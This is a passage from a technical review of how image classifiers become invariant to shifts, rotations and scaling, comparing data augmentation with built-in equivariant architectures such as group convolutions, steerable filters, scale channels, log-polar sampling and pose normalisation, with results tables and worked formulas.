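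| Training | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, worst | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, worst | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.3 | 26.0 | 92.6 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| One random transformation | 99.5 | 95.8 | 90.0 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 32.9 |
| Worst of ten | 99.5 | 97.3 | 91.3 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 52.8 |
| Worst of ten, with vote | 99.4 | 97.0 | 93.4 | 77.3 | 74.9 | 56.5 |

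Ordinary augmentation nearly solved the problem on MNIST and raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 56 points, but it added only 1.5 points on ImageNet. Drawing from a wider range there, with rotations up to 40°, added 2.4 points. Training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image added 21 points, probably because rare failures then turn up in training more often. If 1% of the allowed transformations cause a network to misclassify an image, one random draw has a 1% chance of producing a failure, and ten draws have about a 10% chance.

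The ImageNet result for ordinary augmentation may understate what the method can do. The network trained this way scored 68.6% on randomly transformed images but only 66.0% on unaltered ones, perhaps because almost every training image had black corners, which unaltered images lack. Consistent with this, voting over transformed copies raised its accuracy on unaltered images to 72.4%. Its worst-case accuracy under shifts alone fell from 60.4% to 45.7%, close to the 45.2% of a network trained without random crops. The new transformations may therefore have replaced the usual crops instead of adding to them.

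Training on the worst of ten transformed copies takes about six times as long, because the network must evaluate all ten before learning from one. Voting needs no retraining, but it multiplies the time per test image by the number of copies. Even with both methods, accuracy on ImageNet was 18 percentage points lower under the worst transformation than on unaltered images.

Another way to train for the worst case is to penalise changes in the output directly. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, add a term to the loss, for example

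λ ‖f(Tx) − f(x)‖²,

where T is a transformation that the search found to be harmful and λ sets the weight of the penalty. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the worst-case error by about a fifth compared with earlier augmentation methods, at no extra computational cost.

### Architecture and data compared

If varied training images can replace architecture, networks of very different design should become equally tolerant of shifts when they train on the same images. Gunasekar tested this by centring CIFAR pictures, 32 pixels wide, on a plain canvas 48 pixels wide, training the networks on these images, and then measuring their accuracy with the picture moved by up to 8 pixels in each direction. The whole picture stayed in the frame, so any loss of accuracy came from the change of position.

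Without augmentation, a ResNet-18 lost about 10% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the picture was in the worst position, while a vision transformer and a network with only fully connected layers lost up to 30–50%. Training with flips and random crops that moved the picture by at most 4 pixels made a ResNet-18 with group normalisation almost perfectly tolerant of shifts. Its accuracy was 96.0% at the best position and 95.6% at the worst, so it had learned to handle shifts twice as large as those in training.

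With stronger augmentation, which added colour changes, erased patches and blends of two images, the transformer matched the ResNet in accuracy and tolerance of shifts. When Gunasekar removed only the shifts from this augmentation, the transformer's accuracy on centred pictures still rose from 77.6% to 95.1%, but its tolerance of shifts hardly improved. The transformer therefore had to see objects in different positions to learn to tolerate shifts, as the other kinds of variety were not enough. All these figures are averages over pictures, not worst-case accuracies.

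Bouchacourt and colleagues asked where the invariance of networks trained on ImageNet comes from. They compared a ResNet-18 with a vision transformer, each untrained, trained without augmentation, and trained with it. Let d be the distance between the features of an image and those of its transformed copy, and let b be the distance between the features of one image and those of a transformed copy of another, randomly chosen image. Their measure is

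invariance = (b − d) / b,

which is 1 if the features don't change at all and 0 if the copy is no closer than an unrelated picture.

Training raised invariance to shifts in both networks, and most of the rise occurred without augmentation. The transformer was slightly more invariant than the ResNet before and after training. Training did not change average invariance to enlargement, and it lowered invariance to rotation. This fits the view that networks learn the invariance a task needs, since most photographs are upright and orientation can help identify an object.

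To check this more directly, Bouchacourt and colleagues looked for transformations that make two images of the same class more alike. The best transformations differed from class to class, and 78% of them changed colour or lighting instead of geometry. For fabrics such as velvet and wool, which have no natural upright position, the best was often a rotation. The networks also tended to become more invariant during training to the transformations that ranked highest. However, every network was trained on ImageNet, so the study doesn't show what would happen with less varied photographs.

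Two papers from 2026 confirm that augmentation changes a network's features as well as the labels it assigns. *SEIS* reports that training a ResNet-18 on shifted, rotated and resized copies of images raised an invariance score for its deepest layer from about 0.28 to 0.41. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, transformers trained to classify 3D shapes became more invariant to rotation as the number of rotated copies in the training data grew.

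### The Lie derivative

The broadest comparison of architectures covers 410 ready-trained classifiers. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure how fast a network's output starts to change when a transformation begins. Let T_t shift an image by t, where t can be a fraction of a pixel, and let T′_t be the matching shift of the output. The Lie derivative of f at x is

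Lf(x) = the derivative with respect to t, at t = 0, of (T′_t)⁻¹ f(T_t x).

In words, one shifts the image slightly, computes the output, shifts the output back and sees how fast the result departs from f(x). For an equivariant function it doesn't depart at all, so the derivative is zero. A classifier's final output is a list of scores with no position, so there is nothing to shift back, and the derivative is simply the rate at which the scores change. For rotation, t is an angle. The local equivariance error summarises the result in one number:

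error = the mean over x of ‖Lf(x)‖² / (number of outputs).

For example, if a network has two outputs and a small shift changes them at rates of 0.3 and −0.1 per pixel, the error for that image is (0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.05.

More accurate models had lower errors for shifts, rotations and shears. Among models of similar accuracy, Gruver and colleagues found no significant difference between convolutional networks and the other architectures. Larger models had lower errors within the same family, as did models trained on more data. Zhang's blur also lowered the error of a ResNet-50, but by less than the largest reductions from scale or training. But in the closest comparison, a ResNeXt-50, which is almost identical to ResNet-50, better training reduced the error by about as much as the blur did.

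Gruver and colleagues explain this by the layers that cause aliasing, which all these architectures contain. No architecture therefore starts with exact equivariance, but a large, well-trained model can learn to compensate. They used the chain rule to divide a network's equivariance error among its layers. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from subsampling and nonlinearities, and in transformers the largest share came from cutting the image into patches. Their results support both the sampling account and the learning account, because aliasing causes the error and training is one way to reduce it.

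The measure has two weaknesses. It covers only the start of a transformation, whereas Engstrom and colleagues found failures scattered over a range of 60°. It also depends on the size of the scores, so doubling every score would quadruple the error without changing any label. Some training methods make networks less confident, which alone could lower the error. But the trend was similar when Gruver and colleagues measured label consistency under shifts of up to 10 pixels, so neither weakness is likely to explain the trend. The correlation doesn't show that equivariance causes accuracy, since better training could improve both.

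### Very large datasets

*Benefit of Structured Representations* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2026) compared an ordinary ConvNeXt with one that has quarter-turn symmetry built in. When both were trained from scratch on nine datasets of 3,300 to 262,000 images, the built-in symmetry raised accuracy by 10.3 points on average. The advantage shrank by about 9.7 points for each tenfold increase in the number of images, which puts the break-even point near 267,000 images. When both networks were first trained on ImageNet, the ordinary one was 2.8 points more accurate. The evidence is mixed for datasets far larger than ImageNet.

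This is good evidence that training data can replace a built-in symmetry for accuracy on unrotated images. The test included no rotated images, so it doesn't show whether the ordinary network became invariant to rotation.

Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, trained versions of DINOv2 on 1 million to 142 million images. DINOv2 learns by matching the features of different crops of one photograph. The usual method also alters the colours of each crop separately, which forces the features to ignore colour. The researchers instead altered all the crops of a photograph in the same way, which kept the variety without forcing the features to ignore colour. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 1.3 points with the smallest dataset and by 0.4 with the largest. They conclude that augmentation helps mainly by enlarging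 the dataset rather than by enforcing invariance.

The experiment does not fully support this conclusion for geometric invariance. Every version still had to match crops from different parts of the photograph, so training pushed all of them towards shift invariance. The experiment does show that random resizing becomes unnecessary for accuracy. Among the versions trained on 142 million images without colour changes, the one with random resizing scored 83.5% and the one without it scored 83.4%.

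The standard DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images with random crops and left-right flips but no rotations, which left its features sensitive to rotation. *What DINO saw* (2026) tests the features with a simple readout that uses them to label each region of a photograph. The score, which measures overlap with the correct regions and has a maximum of 1, was 0.762 for unaltered photographs and 0.760 after a cyclic shift. It fell to 0.456 after a quarter turn, even though the experimenters turned the features back before applying the readout. Training on a very large collection of mostly upright photographs had not made the model handle rotation well. The result for shifts also depends on the test, since the worst realistic one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's nearest neighbour for 38% of images.

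Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, found a similar decline when they rotated written characters by up to 90°. The features of CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, another model trained on captioned images, became less like those of the upright character, and DINOv2's changed most. They also showed complete vision-language models pairs of photographs, one upright and one rotated, and the models named the objects almost perfectly. But the models could have relied on the upright photograph, so this doesn't show that they could recognise the rotated one.

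Their test of size is more informative. They showed a full-size character beside either a copy shrunk to between 0.1 and 0.9 of that size or a different shrunken character, and asked whether the two were the same. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 98.8% of the time for printed English letters and 79.7% for characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare. It scored 98.8% on those 50 scripts when both characters were full size, so the difficulty came from the change of size. The model, trained on an enormous collection of images, had learned to ignore size for letters it must have seen very often, but did so much less well for other characters.

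### Accuracy on upright images and labels that depend on orientation

Rotated training images can lower accuracy on upright ones. When Hölzl and colleagues added random quarter turns to the training of the ordinary ConvNeXt, its accuracy fell by 7.7 points on average. It lost 13.1 points on aircraft and 14.9 on household and office objects, but about one point or less on materials, food and tissue slides, where orientation matters less. These three datasets also seem to be among the largest of the nine, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference. Bouchacourt and colleagues found that even an ordinary random resized crop lowered accuracy for about 12% of ImageNet classes, in one case by 22 points, although it raised the average.

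Yang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, there is no such trade-off if a transformation never changes the correct label, or the probabilities of the possible labels. A network that minimises the worst-case loss then also minimises the ordinary loss. For such transformations, any loss of accuracy must therefore come from too little data, too small a network or imperfect training. The results of Engstrom and colleagues suggest that this loss is avoidable in practice for small rotations, since training on the worst of ten did not change ImageNet accuracy on unaltered images.

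The condition fails when orientation determines the label. If a 6 turned upside down were identical to a 9, augmentation with rotations through the full circle would label the same picture sometimes 6 and sometimes 9. A network could do no better than give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on every such picture, however much data it had.

Rotated sixes and nines are easier to tell apart when they are handwritten. Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained transformer on MNIST digits rotated by any angle, and it misclassified only 1.14% of new ones. Sixes and nines make up about a fifth of the digits, so if they had been indistinguishable, the error would have been about 10%. Small differences in how people write the two digits must have been enough to tell most of them apart.

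Training on captions raises the same problem for a much wider range of images. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) points out that a class label such as "dog" stays the same whichever way the dog faces, so training on labels favours features that ignore viewpoint. Captions may mention the viewpoint, so training on them favours features that preserve it. Training on more captioned images could therefore make a model such as CLIP better at describing an object's orientation without making its features more invariant.

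## The view that rotation and scale should be built into the network

Training on rotated and resized images teaches a network to tolerate the changes those images contain. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026), in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, argue that a vision system should be able to see a new object at one distance and recognise it at others, if its architecture already contains the rule by which images change with distance. Convolution already builds in this kind of rule for shifts, and the same argument applies to rotation in the plane. If the argument is right, a network could have online invariance to rotation and scale without any rotated or resized training images.

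### One filter at four quarter turns

An ordinary convolutional layer fails under rotation because a rotated image needs rotated filters. Taco Cohen and Max Welling's 2016 group-equivariant network supplies them. A group is a set of transformations that contains the inverse of each member and the combination of any two. For example, rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group of four. A layer built on this group applies each filter in all four orientations, using a single set of weights.

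Suppose a 2 × 2 filter adds the two pixels on its right and subtracts the two on its left, and the layer then replaces negative results with zero. Turning the filter anticlockwise by 90°, 180° and 270° points its positive side up, left and down respectively. The image has rows [0,0,1], [0,0,1] and [0,0,0]. Turning it 90° anticlockwise changes its rows to [1,1,0], [0,0,0] and [0,0,0]. The table gives the two rows of each feature map.

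| Positive side of the filter | Map, original image | Sum | Map, turned image | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | [0,2], [0,1] | 3 | [0,0], [0,0] | 0 |
| Top | [0,0], [0,1] | 1 | [2,1], [0,0] | 3 |
| Left | [0,0], [0,0] | 0 | [0,1], [0,0] | 1 |
| Bottom | [0,0], [0,0] | 0 | [0,0], [0,0] | 0 |

Each original map reappears one line further down the table, turned by 90° like the image. The four sums shift from (3,1,0,0) to (0,3,1,0), but their total is still 4 and their maximum still 3. A readout that receives only the total or the maximum is therefore invariant to quarter turns.

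This works for any filter and any image. Let R be a quarter turn and let fₖ be the filter f after k quarter turns. The rule for rotated images, f∗(Rx) = R((R⁻¹f)∗x), then gives

fₖ∗(Rx) = R(fₖ₋₁∗x),

where f₋₁ is the same as f₃. The next layer has separate weights for each of the four maps. Turning one of its filters means turning all these weights and also moving each set of weights on to the next map. The maps then change places in the same way after every layer, and the network pools over the four orientations only at the end. Pooling after the first layer would also give invariance, but the network would then lose track of whether two strokes are parallel or at right angles.

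A simpler way to get exact invariance is to run an ordinary network on all four turned copies of an image and average the outputs. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks*, compared this with building the symmetry into every layer. They used Mamba networks rather than convolutional ones. Mamba networks process the patches of an image one after another along fixed paths, carrying information forward from patch to patch. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, averaging scored 84.5% and the built-in symmetry 88.6% for the same amount of computation. Averaging needs four passes through the network, so the researchers had to halve the number of features to keep the computation equal.

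### Steerable filters

Quarter turns are the only rotations that move every pixel on a square grid exactly onto another. Singh and colleagues mention HexaConv, a network that gets more rotations by using the sixfold symmetry of a hexagonal grid. For finer angles, designers use steerable filters, whose response at any angle is a weighted sum of the responses of a few fixed filters.

For example, let L_u and L_v measure how fast the brightness of a slightly blurred image rises to the right and upwards. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2024), in *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, give the rate of change in any direction φ as

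L_φ = L_u cos φ + L_v sin φ.

If L_u is 3 and L_v is 4, the response at about 53°, where the cosine is 0.6 and the sine 0.8, is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. This is the largest response at any angle, and it equals √(L_u² + L_v²). Rotating the image changes L_u and L_v but not this maximum, so the maximum is invariant to rotation by any angle. Second derivatives, which respond to bars and blobs, need three fixed filters:

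L_φφ = L_uu cos² φ + 2 L_uv cos φ sin φ + L_vv sin² φ.

*Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors* (2026) lists two networks, SFCNN and E2-CNN, that use steerable filters to handle arbitrary angles.

The formulas are exact only for continuous images, and applying the nonlinearity to L_u and L_v separately can break equivariance. For example, replacing negative numbers with zero would leave the pair (3, 4) unchanged, but after a half turn the pair would be (−3, −4), and both numbers would become zero. A designer can instead apply the nonlinearity to the length √(L_u² + L_v²) and either discard the direction or leave it unchanged. Another option is to apply it to the responses at a fixed set of angles, but equivariance is then exact only for those angles.

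Even for quarter turns, built-in rotation symmetry is not always exact in practice. Zhao and colleagues found that their network's results changed slightly when the width of an image was not a multiple of the network's total subsampling factor, because turning the image then changed how the network divided it into patches. When they rotated ImageNet-100 images in steps of 15°, the built-in symmetry kept accuracy constant at quarter turns. At the angles in between, accuracy was lower but still higher than the ordinary network's.

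### Comparison with rotated training images

Direct comparisons favour built-in symmetries over data augmentation less consistently than Singh and colleagues claim. They write that architectures with built-in symmetries consistently perform better, even with abundant data and computation. Zhao and colleagues trained an ordinary network and one with built-in quarter turns on the 130,000 training images of ImageNet-100, with four ranges of random rotation. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and its third column gives the lowest accuracy at 90°, 180° or 270°.

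| Rotations in training | Ordinary network, upright | Ordinary network, lowest after a turn | Built-in symmetry, all four positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 | 74.9 | 88.5 |
| Up to 30° | 87.8 | 75.7 | 88.6 |
| Up to 120° | 86.5 | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| Any angle | 86.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |

Augmenting the training images with rotations through all angles removed most of the ordinary network's sensitivity to rotation, shrinking the accuracy gap between upright and turned images from 13.1 points to 1.5. But accuracy on upright images also fell by 1.5 points, and the network with built-in symmetry was 2 to 3.5 points more accurate at every orientation, with a third as many weights. Without augmentation, its advantage on upright images was half a point, which could be chance because the test set has only 5,000 images.

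The size of the dataset may explain part of this result. Hölzl and colleagues estimated that the advantage of built-in quarter turns falls to zero at 267,000 images, and ImageNet-100 has about half that many. Their fitted line predicts an advantage of about 3 points at 130,000 images, which is more than Zhao and colleagues found for upright images, although the networks and datasets differ.

The tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) describes work that found the opposite trend. Networks with built-in symmetry improved faster in accuracy as the data grew, while networks trained with augmentation could be more accurate when data were scarce. The tutorial also cites studies suggesting that exact symmetry may slow improvement on large datasets, and it advises against a general rule that more data favors either approach.

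Augmentation can also make a network's features more equivariant. In *SEIS*, it raised an equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) adds a penalty that grows as the weights move away from those of an equivariant network. In a small experiment, this method produced equivariant networks without restricting their layers, so a designer doesn't have to choose strictly between augmentation and built-in equivariance.

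### When orientation carries information

A network that treats all four quarter turns alike can't use the fact that the sky is usually at the top of a photograph. Zhao and colleagues tested how much this matters in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. The table shows the overlap between predicted and correct regions as a percentage, for the larger of their two network sizes.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Built-in symmetry | Ordinary network's loss on turned images |
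|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K (everyday scenes) | 41.7 | 39.9 | 22.1 |
| Cityscapes (streets) | 79.0 | 80.4 | 39.6 |
| LoveDA (aerial) | 40.9 | 44.0 | 1.7 |
| Potsdam (aerial) | 56.1 | 62.0 | 3.0 |

Built-in symmetry helped most on aerial images, which have no natural upright position. On upright scenes it lowered the score by 1.8 points in one case and raised it by 1.3 in the other. The network with built-in symmetry also had only 25 million weights instead of 82 million, and Zhao and colleagues think this smaller size may have reduced its accuracy somewhat on upright scenes.

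The last column supports the view that networks learn invariance from varied images, because the ordinary network became almost insensitive to quarter turns when its training images had no fixed orientation. But built-in symmetry raised the scores on those images by 3 to 6 points, so its benefit can't come only from invariance. One likely reason for the gain is that each shared weight learns from a pattern in all four orientations, so the network learns more from the same images.

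Designers can also build the symmetry into only part of the network. In *Flopping for FLOPs*, Bökman, Nordström and Kahl (2025) made the first half of some vision transformers equivariant and left the second half ordinary. The idea is that early layers need to detect edges and textures in every orientation, while later layers do more specialised work and may need information about which way is up. However, a hybrid network is not guaranteed to be invariant.

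### The cost in computation

Sharing weights reduces the number of weights to learn but not the number of multiplications. A network with as many weights as an ordinary one that uses each weight in four orientations does roughly four times as many multiplications. Bökman and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Klee and colleagues in which rotation-invariant ResNets were usually more accurate on ImageNet than ordinary ones with the same number of weights, but took far longer to train. A fairer comparison would give both networks the same amount of computation, in which case the ordinary one could have many more weights.

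Bökman and colleagues show that the symmetry can reduce the work instead. They consider left-right mirroring and divide the features into two equal halves. Mirroring the image leaves the features x₊ unchanged and reverses the sign of the features x₋. A filter whose left and right sides are mirror images produces the first kind, and a filter that subtracts one side from the other produces the second. A general linear layer would compute

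y₊ = Ax₊ + Bx₋ and y₋ = Cx₊ + Dx₋.

When x₋ changes sign, y₊ must stay the same, so B must be zero. But y₋ must change sign, so C must be zero too. Only A and D remain, which halves the number of multiplications. On the full ImageNet dataset, the larger mirror-equivariant versions of ConvNeXt, vision transformers and a third design used half the computation of the ordinary versions and matched or exceeded their accuracy.

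*Quick ViTs* (Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all eight combinations of quarter turns and mirroring. A linear layer that maps eight features to eight normally needs 64 multiplications, but this method needs 12. In a very large vision transformer trained on ImageNet, it reduced total computation by about 40% without lowering accuracy. The saving was smaller than for a single layer because many later layers were ordinary. One version remained invariant throughout, so exact invariance to quarter turns doesn't have to reduce accuracy on ImageNet, even though most of its photographs are upright.

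Reducing the number of multiplications doesn't always reduce running time by as much, because graphics processors handle some operations less efficiently than others. Nordström and colleagues found that this limit matters less as the layers get wider. Zhao and colleagues' network was 1.2 times slower than the ordinary one, though it needed the same number of multiplications. So the objection about computation largely no longer holds for quarter turns and mirroring, but these results don't cover finer angles or changes of size.

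Bökman and colleagues also use efficiency to answer the old objection that networks learn symmetry from data anyway. They argue that if networks do learn it, one might as well build it in and save the computation. This is convincing for mirroring, since everyday objects appear facing both ways and standard augmentation includes flips. It is weaker for rotation, because Bouchacourt and colleagues found that ordinary ImageNet training lowered invariance to rotation. Bökman and colleagues also point out that dividing features equally between the two kinds may not be best, and that training methods developed for ordinary layers may suit equivariant layers less well.

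### Parallel scale channels

Scaling is harder to build in than quarter turns. Four quarter turns restore an image, but repeated doubling never does, so a network can cover only a limited range of sizes. It can cover that range by applying larger and smaller versions of its filters to one image, or the same filters to larger and smaller copies of the image. Perzanowski and Lindeberg resize the filters. Their network consists of parallel copies of one subnetwork, called scale channels, which have the same weights but filters of different widths.

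They construct each filter from a bell curve of width σ,

g(u, v; σ) = exp(−(u² + v²) / 2σ²) / (2πσ²),

and its derivatives. With subscripts marking derivatives, a filter of order two is

w = σ(C₁g_u + C₂g_v) + σ²(C₁₁g_uu + 2C₁₂g_uv + C₂₂g_vv).

Training adjusts the five weights C, and the designer sets σ. Brightness changes more gradually in an enlarged image, and the factors σ and σ² compensate for this. For example, if brightness rises by 10 over five pixels, the slope is 2. In an image twice as large, it rises by 10 over ten pixels, so the slope is 1. Multiplying the first slope by σ = 1 and the second by σ = 2 gives 2 both times.

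The proof generalises this example. Enlarge an image x by a factor S to get x′, so that x′(Su, Sv) = x(u, v). Let L be the original image blurred with a bell curve of width σ, and L′ the enlarged image blurred with width Sσ. Since the image and the bell curve have grown by the same factor, matching points have the same blurred value:

L′(Su, Sv; Sσ) = L(u, v; σ).

A first derivative of L′ is 1/S times the matching derivative of L, but it is multiplied by Sσ instead of σ, so S cancels. A second derivative is 1/S² times as large and is multiplied by S²σ², so S cancels again. The filter's response is therefore the same at matching points. A nonlinearity that acts on each number separately preserves this equality, and so does a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. The next layer therefore receives matching maps, and the same argument applies to it.

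Enlarging an object thus moves the network's response from one scale channel to another without changing the response itself. Taking the largest value over all positions and channels therefore gives an invariant result. The proof requires a channel for every possible filter width, but the actual networks had six, each with filters √2 ≈ 1.41 times as wide as the one before. Doubling an object's size moves the response two channels along. The match is exact only if the size changes by a power of √2, a suitable channel exists, and the pixel grid doesn't interfere.

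Perzanowski and Lindeberg trained their networks at a single image size and tested them at nine sizes from half to twice as large, a range of a factor of four. They used three datasets with ten categories each and three ways of combining the channels:

| Dataset | Accuracy at the training size (%) | Effect of other sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 94.3 | Almost none, except a slight drop at small sizes |
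| CIFAR-10 | 92.2–92.5 | Small when the network took the maximum over channels or a smooth version of it |
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 88.2–89.5 | Little or none up to double size, but a drop of up to 9–11.5 points at half size |

They attribute the losses at small sizes mainly to the pixel grid and the detail lost in shrinking. On STL-10, the mirrored borders they added to fill out the smaller test images may also have contributed.

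Two further results show that the scale channels cause the stability. Single-channel networks lost accuracy sharply on all three datasets as the test size moved away from the training size. In the full network, larger objects were classified mainly by channels with proportionally wider filters, as the proof predicts.

The advantage over augmentation is less certain. Perzanowski and Lindeberg doubt that training on resized copies would work well over such a wide range, but the comparison with single-channel networks trained at one size doesn't test this. Their networks also need a lot of computation, because they don't subsample and every channel adds more. Memory limits restricted the STL-10 network to batches of 17 images. The datasets had ten categories and at most a few tens of thousands of training images, so it is unclear whether scale channels would still help on a dataset like ImageNet.

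### Log-polar sampling

Another method changes the image so that rotation and scaling become shifts, which convolution already handles. It describes each point by its angle θ around the centre of the image and the logarithm of its distance r from the centre. If the image is enlarged s times and turned by φ, each point moves according to

(ln r, θ) → (ln r + ln s, θ + φ).

Doubling the size adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the first coordinate of every point. In a picture with these two coordinates as its axes, the object therefore moves sideways when it grows, and up or down when it turns. The shift in angle is cyclic, because 360° is the same as 0°, but the shift in size is not, so an object can leave the sampled range at either end.

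Heruth (2026), in *S2P-Net*, combined this with a Fourier transform, which describes the brightness around each ring as a sum of waves. Turning the object moves the waves around the ring but doesn't change their heights. Heruth's network keeps only the heights, takes their mean and maximum over all rings, and passes these 64 numbers to a small classifier with 6,564 weights. Heruth compared it with an ordinary convolutional network that had 2.1 million weights and a fully connected readout.

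The dataset had 80 photographs of hexagonal nuts, electrical connectors, washers and cubes. Heruth trained the networks on rotated but not resized copies of three quarters of the photographs and tested the networks on resized copies of the rest. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over 12 rotations and five training runs. The polar version is the same as the log-polar one except that its rings are evenly spaced.

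| Object size relative to training | Ordinary network | Polar | Log-polar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20.8 | 52.2 | 72.6 |
| 0.7 | 37.4 | 61.6 | 72.2 |
| 0.8 | 87.3 | 60.7 | 71.8 |
| 1.0 | 99.8 | 95.6 | 93.5 |
| 1.2 | 97.6 | 95.9 | 94.0 |
| 1.4 | 81.0 | 89.8 | 89.9 |

At 0.6 times the training size, the ordinary network's accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing among four categories. The log-polar network was more stable, but it still lost about 21 percentage points, and the ordinary network was more accurate at 0.8 to 1.2 times the training size. Part of the ordinary network's drop in accuracy may come from its fully connected readout, so this test provides little evidence about convolutional networks with global average pooling.

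Log-polar sampling also reduces tolerance to shifts, because every coordinate depends on the choice of centre. When Heruth moved the objects by 20% of the image width, the log-polar network's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 40.8%, and the ordinary network's from 100% to 51.1%. Covering part of the object also lowered the log-polar network's accuracy more, to an average of 54.5% compared with 76.7% for the ordinary network. A patch that covers part of a ring can change all the wave heights for that ring.

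Training on rotated images removed the polar network's advantage on rotated objects, even with this tiny dataset. With three training photographs per category and no rotated copies, the ordinary network scored 89.7% on upright objects and 19.1% on upside-down ones, while the polar network scored between 69% and 75% at every angle. With about 62 training photographs and random rotations, both networks scored 100% at all 12 angles. That test used only 18 photographs of plain objects, so it shows that an ordinary network trained with rotations can match a polar one on an easy task, but not how much data a harder task would need.

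### Bringing the image to a standard pose

A network doesn't need to handle every pose if an earlier step moves, turns and resizes each object to a standard one. Suppose this step estimates the pose h(x) of an image x, expressed as the transformation that would produce x from the standard pose. It then undoes that transformation and passes h(x)⁻¹x to the classifier. If the estimate follows the object correctly, so that h(Tx) = T h(x), then

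h(Tx)⁻¹Tx = h(x)⁻¹T⁻¹Tx = h(x)⁻¹x.

The classifier therefore receives the same image whatever T was, and it can be any network. Shifman and Weiss's crop selection works this way for small shifts. The difficulty is estimating T accurately, because an error changes the classifier's entire input.

A simple estimate of an object's position is its centroid, the average position of all pixels weighted by their brightness. Heruth separated each object from its plain background, computed its centroid and cropped the photograph around it. The log-polar network then scored 93.3% however far off-centre the original crop was. Heruth did not apply this correction to the ordinary network, so that network's lower scores don't show that it would benefit less from it. Singh and colleagues point out that the centroid method assumes the object is surrounded by zero-valued pixels and can fail when the object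 reaches the edge of the image. A cluttered background would presumably also pull the centroid away from the object.

The spatial transformer, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2015, learns to estimate the pose instead. A small network takes the image and predicts the parameters of a transformation, such as the six needed to combine shifting, rotating, stretching and shearing. A second step resamples the image accordingly, and the classifier processes the result. Every step is differentiable, so classification errors can train the small network without pose labels. But if the small network is an ordinary convolutional network, it is not guaranteed to satisfy h(Tx) = T h(x). It may fail at angles and sizes absent from its training data, so the classifier's original problem can recur in the pose estimate.

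Heruth also describes polar transformer networks, which combine a learned step of this kind with polar sampling. The learned step then has to find only the object's centre, because the coordinates handle angle and size. Perzanowski and Lindeberg mention a 2025 proposal by Rahman and colleagues to add such a normalising step, called a canonicaliser, to networks that are already trained.

Some objects have no unique standard pose. A square looks the same after every quarter turn, so it does not matter which of its four poses is chosen. If one corner is slightly darker, the choice matters, and a little noise could change the estimated pose and rotate the classifier's input by 90°. Standardising orientation also discards any information the orientation carried, as pooling over rotated filters does.

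### Rotation in depth

None of these methods handles rotation in depth. Three-dimensional rotations form a group, but they act on the object rather than the picture, so rearranging filters or pixels cannot supply the surfaces that come into view. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025), which is about locating objects in space from a single camera image, notes more generally that a suitable equivariance may not exist, while augmentation is simple and fast.

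A designer could build in the geometry of three-dimensional rotation if the network first reconstructed the object's shape, but the network would still have to infer the hidden surfaces. Built-in symmetry could therefore give only limited help with rotation in depth, where Abbas and Deny's networks did worst. It could help more with rotation in the image plane, which most of those networks handled only slightly better.

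## Whether learned invariance carries over to new objects and new conditions

A symmetry built into a network applies to every object, including those absent from the training data. A network that learned its invariance from shifted or rotated images may have learned an equally general rule, or it may tolerate these changes only in images like those it trained on. *A hierarchical framework for object recognition* (2014) argued that a deep network's invariance for one class of object does not transfer to other classes, so the network has not learned the transformation itself. Results from later experiments are more mixed.

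### Objects learned in one position

Biscione and Bowers trained networks on pictures at the left edge of a canvas and tested whether they recognised the same pictures elsewhere on it. They used five datasets with ten classes each: MNIST digits, handwritten Japanese characters, clothing, grey renderings of 3D models from the ShapeNet collection, and Leek10, which has only one picture of each object. Every network reached at least 95% accuracy at the left edge, so a network's low accuracy elsewhere can't mean that it failed to learn the pictures.

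Without pretraining, AlexNet failed as completely as the plain VGG-16, and most of the other networks lost accuracy after a short displacement. Adding Zhang's blur to a VGG-16 helped only slightly. DenseNet-121 was the partial exception. Biscione and Bowers suggest that it did better because its layers also have access to the input image and to earlier layers, but they did not test this.

Pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy at new positions for every network and dataset tested. In a test with 26 handwritten letters, VGG-16 scored 84% across the canvas with pretraining and 5% without it, compared with about 4% for guessing. Letters on a black canvas look very different from ImageNet photographs, so the network must have learned something about position that also applied to unfamiliar shapes.

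Biscione and Bowers suspected that ImageNet pretraining produces translation invariance because its random crops move objects around the image. To test this, they pretrained networks on simple datasets instead, with each picture placed at random on the canvas. They then trained the networks on a different dataset at the left edge only, and tested them across the whole canvas. Most combinations scored far above chance, and a VGG-16 pretrained on randomly placed letters scored 97% on digits it had learned in one position. Pretraining can therefore produce translation invariance without natural photographs, as long as the objects' positions vary.

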